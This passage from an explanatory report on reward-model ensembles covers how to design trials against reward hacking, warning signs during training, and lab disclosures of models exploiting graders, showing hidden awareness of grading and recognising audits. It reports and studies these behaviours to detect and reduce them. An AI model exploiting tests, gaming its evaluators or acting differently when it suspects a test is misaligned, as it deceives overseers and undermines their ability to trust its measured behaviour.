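Both comparisons in step 4 are necessary. A noisy score slows training, so after the same number of steps a policy trained on random draws might look safer only because it has changed less. Comparing at equal KL removes that advantage. Comparing at equal compute accounts for random draws needing less compute than averages. If draws and averages reach the same quality at equal KL, the linearity argument holds in practice, and the choice between them should depend on which needs less compute.

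The experimenters could also plant loopholes in the trial. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own exploitable checker. Some need only a particular comment in the code, while others are relatively difficult for the best open coding models. In a trial of ensembles, one loophole could work on one member of five, another on four and a third on all five. Suppose an exploit scores 1 from each member that accepts it and 0 from the rest, while honest work scores 0.7 from every member. The mean and the random draw should then stop only the first loophole, worst-case scoring should stop the first two, and none of these rules should stop the third.

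A trial with planted loopholes also needs a run without any. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for reward hacking, includes runs in an environment with no loophole and runs with a loophole but no remedy. The runs with no loophole show how well training without exploitation would have done, and so how much a cautious rule reduces performance.

The number of seeds limits what the trial can establish. Afrin and Shihab ran a small DPO experiment with three paired seeds, comparing training on randomly chosen prompts with training on prompts where the evaluators disagreed. The disagreement prompts did better by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95% interval for the average ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Their exact test considers every possible combination of signs for the differences, so with k seeds its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ. With three seeds the p-value can't be lower than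 0.25, and at least six are needed to get below 0.05. Testing each policy on thousands of prompts doesn't solve this, because all of a policy's results come from one training run.

### Warning signs during training

| What happens | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while held-out quality stalls or falls | Overoptimization, or a held-out measure that can't detect further improvement | Human review of responses from before and after the split |
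| Disagreement rises | The policy has found responses that only some members overrate | Read the responses with the widest spread |
| Disagreement falls and held-out quality stalls | The policy has found an error that all members share | Use a different kind of evaluator or new human labels |
| Responses get longer or adopt one format | The evaluators reward style | Compare responses of equal length with formatting removed |
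| The five training members score the policy higher than the unused five do | The policy has adapted to those particular members | Draw from a larger pool |
| Two held-out evaluators move in opposite directions | At least one is unreliable on the new responses | Use questions with known answers |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of responses diverged as a policy trained against one of the models, especially when the KL penalty was weak. If the rankings later converge, the policy may have improved, or it may have settled on an exploit that all the models score highly.

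### What laboratories have disclosed

Developers publish some evidence about exploitation in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) collects such disclosures from Anthropic's cards, starting with the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

In 2026, Anthropic reported separately on monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training and on testing it for reward hacking. One of the tests uses coding problems with no honest solution, so any pass counts as exploitation and nobody has to judge quality. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the model exploited the tests 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when prompted not to. Both rates were lower than for earlier Claude models.

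Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers behaviour during training. Digital Applied (2026) reports its figures for coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. In these environments, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes, and 6% were actively exploitative.

None of these figures comes from comparing a policy trained on one evaluator with a policy trained on several, so we can't tell from them whether randomizing or combining evaluators would have lowered them. Anthropic's remedies in 2026 included changes to the training environments. *anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes the company's account of pausing higher-risk environments for several weeks and adding a classifier to monitor them. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Some environments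 stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic later wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

A further problem for any such measurement is that capable models may recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports that 43% of audit transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A fall in measured exploitation could therefore mean that a model exploits its evaluators less often, or only that it does so less often when it suspects a test.
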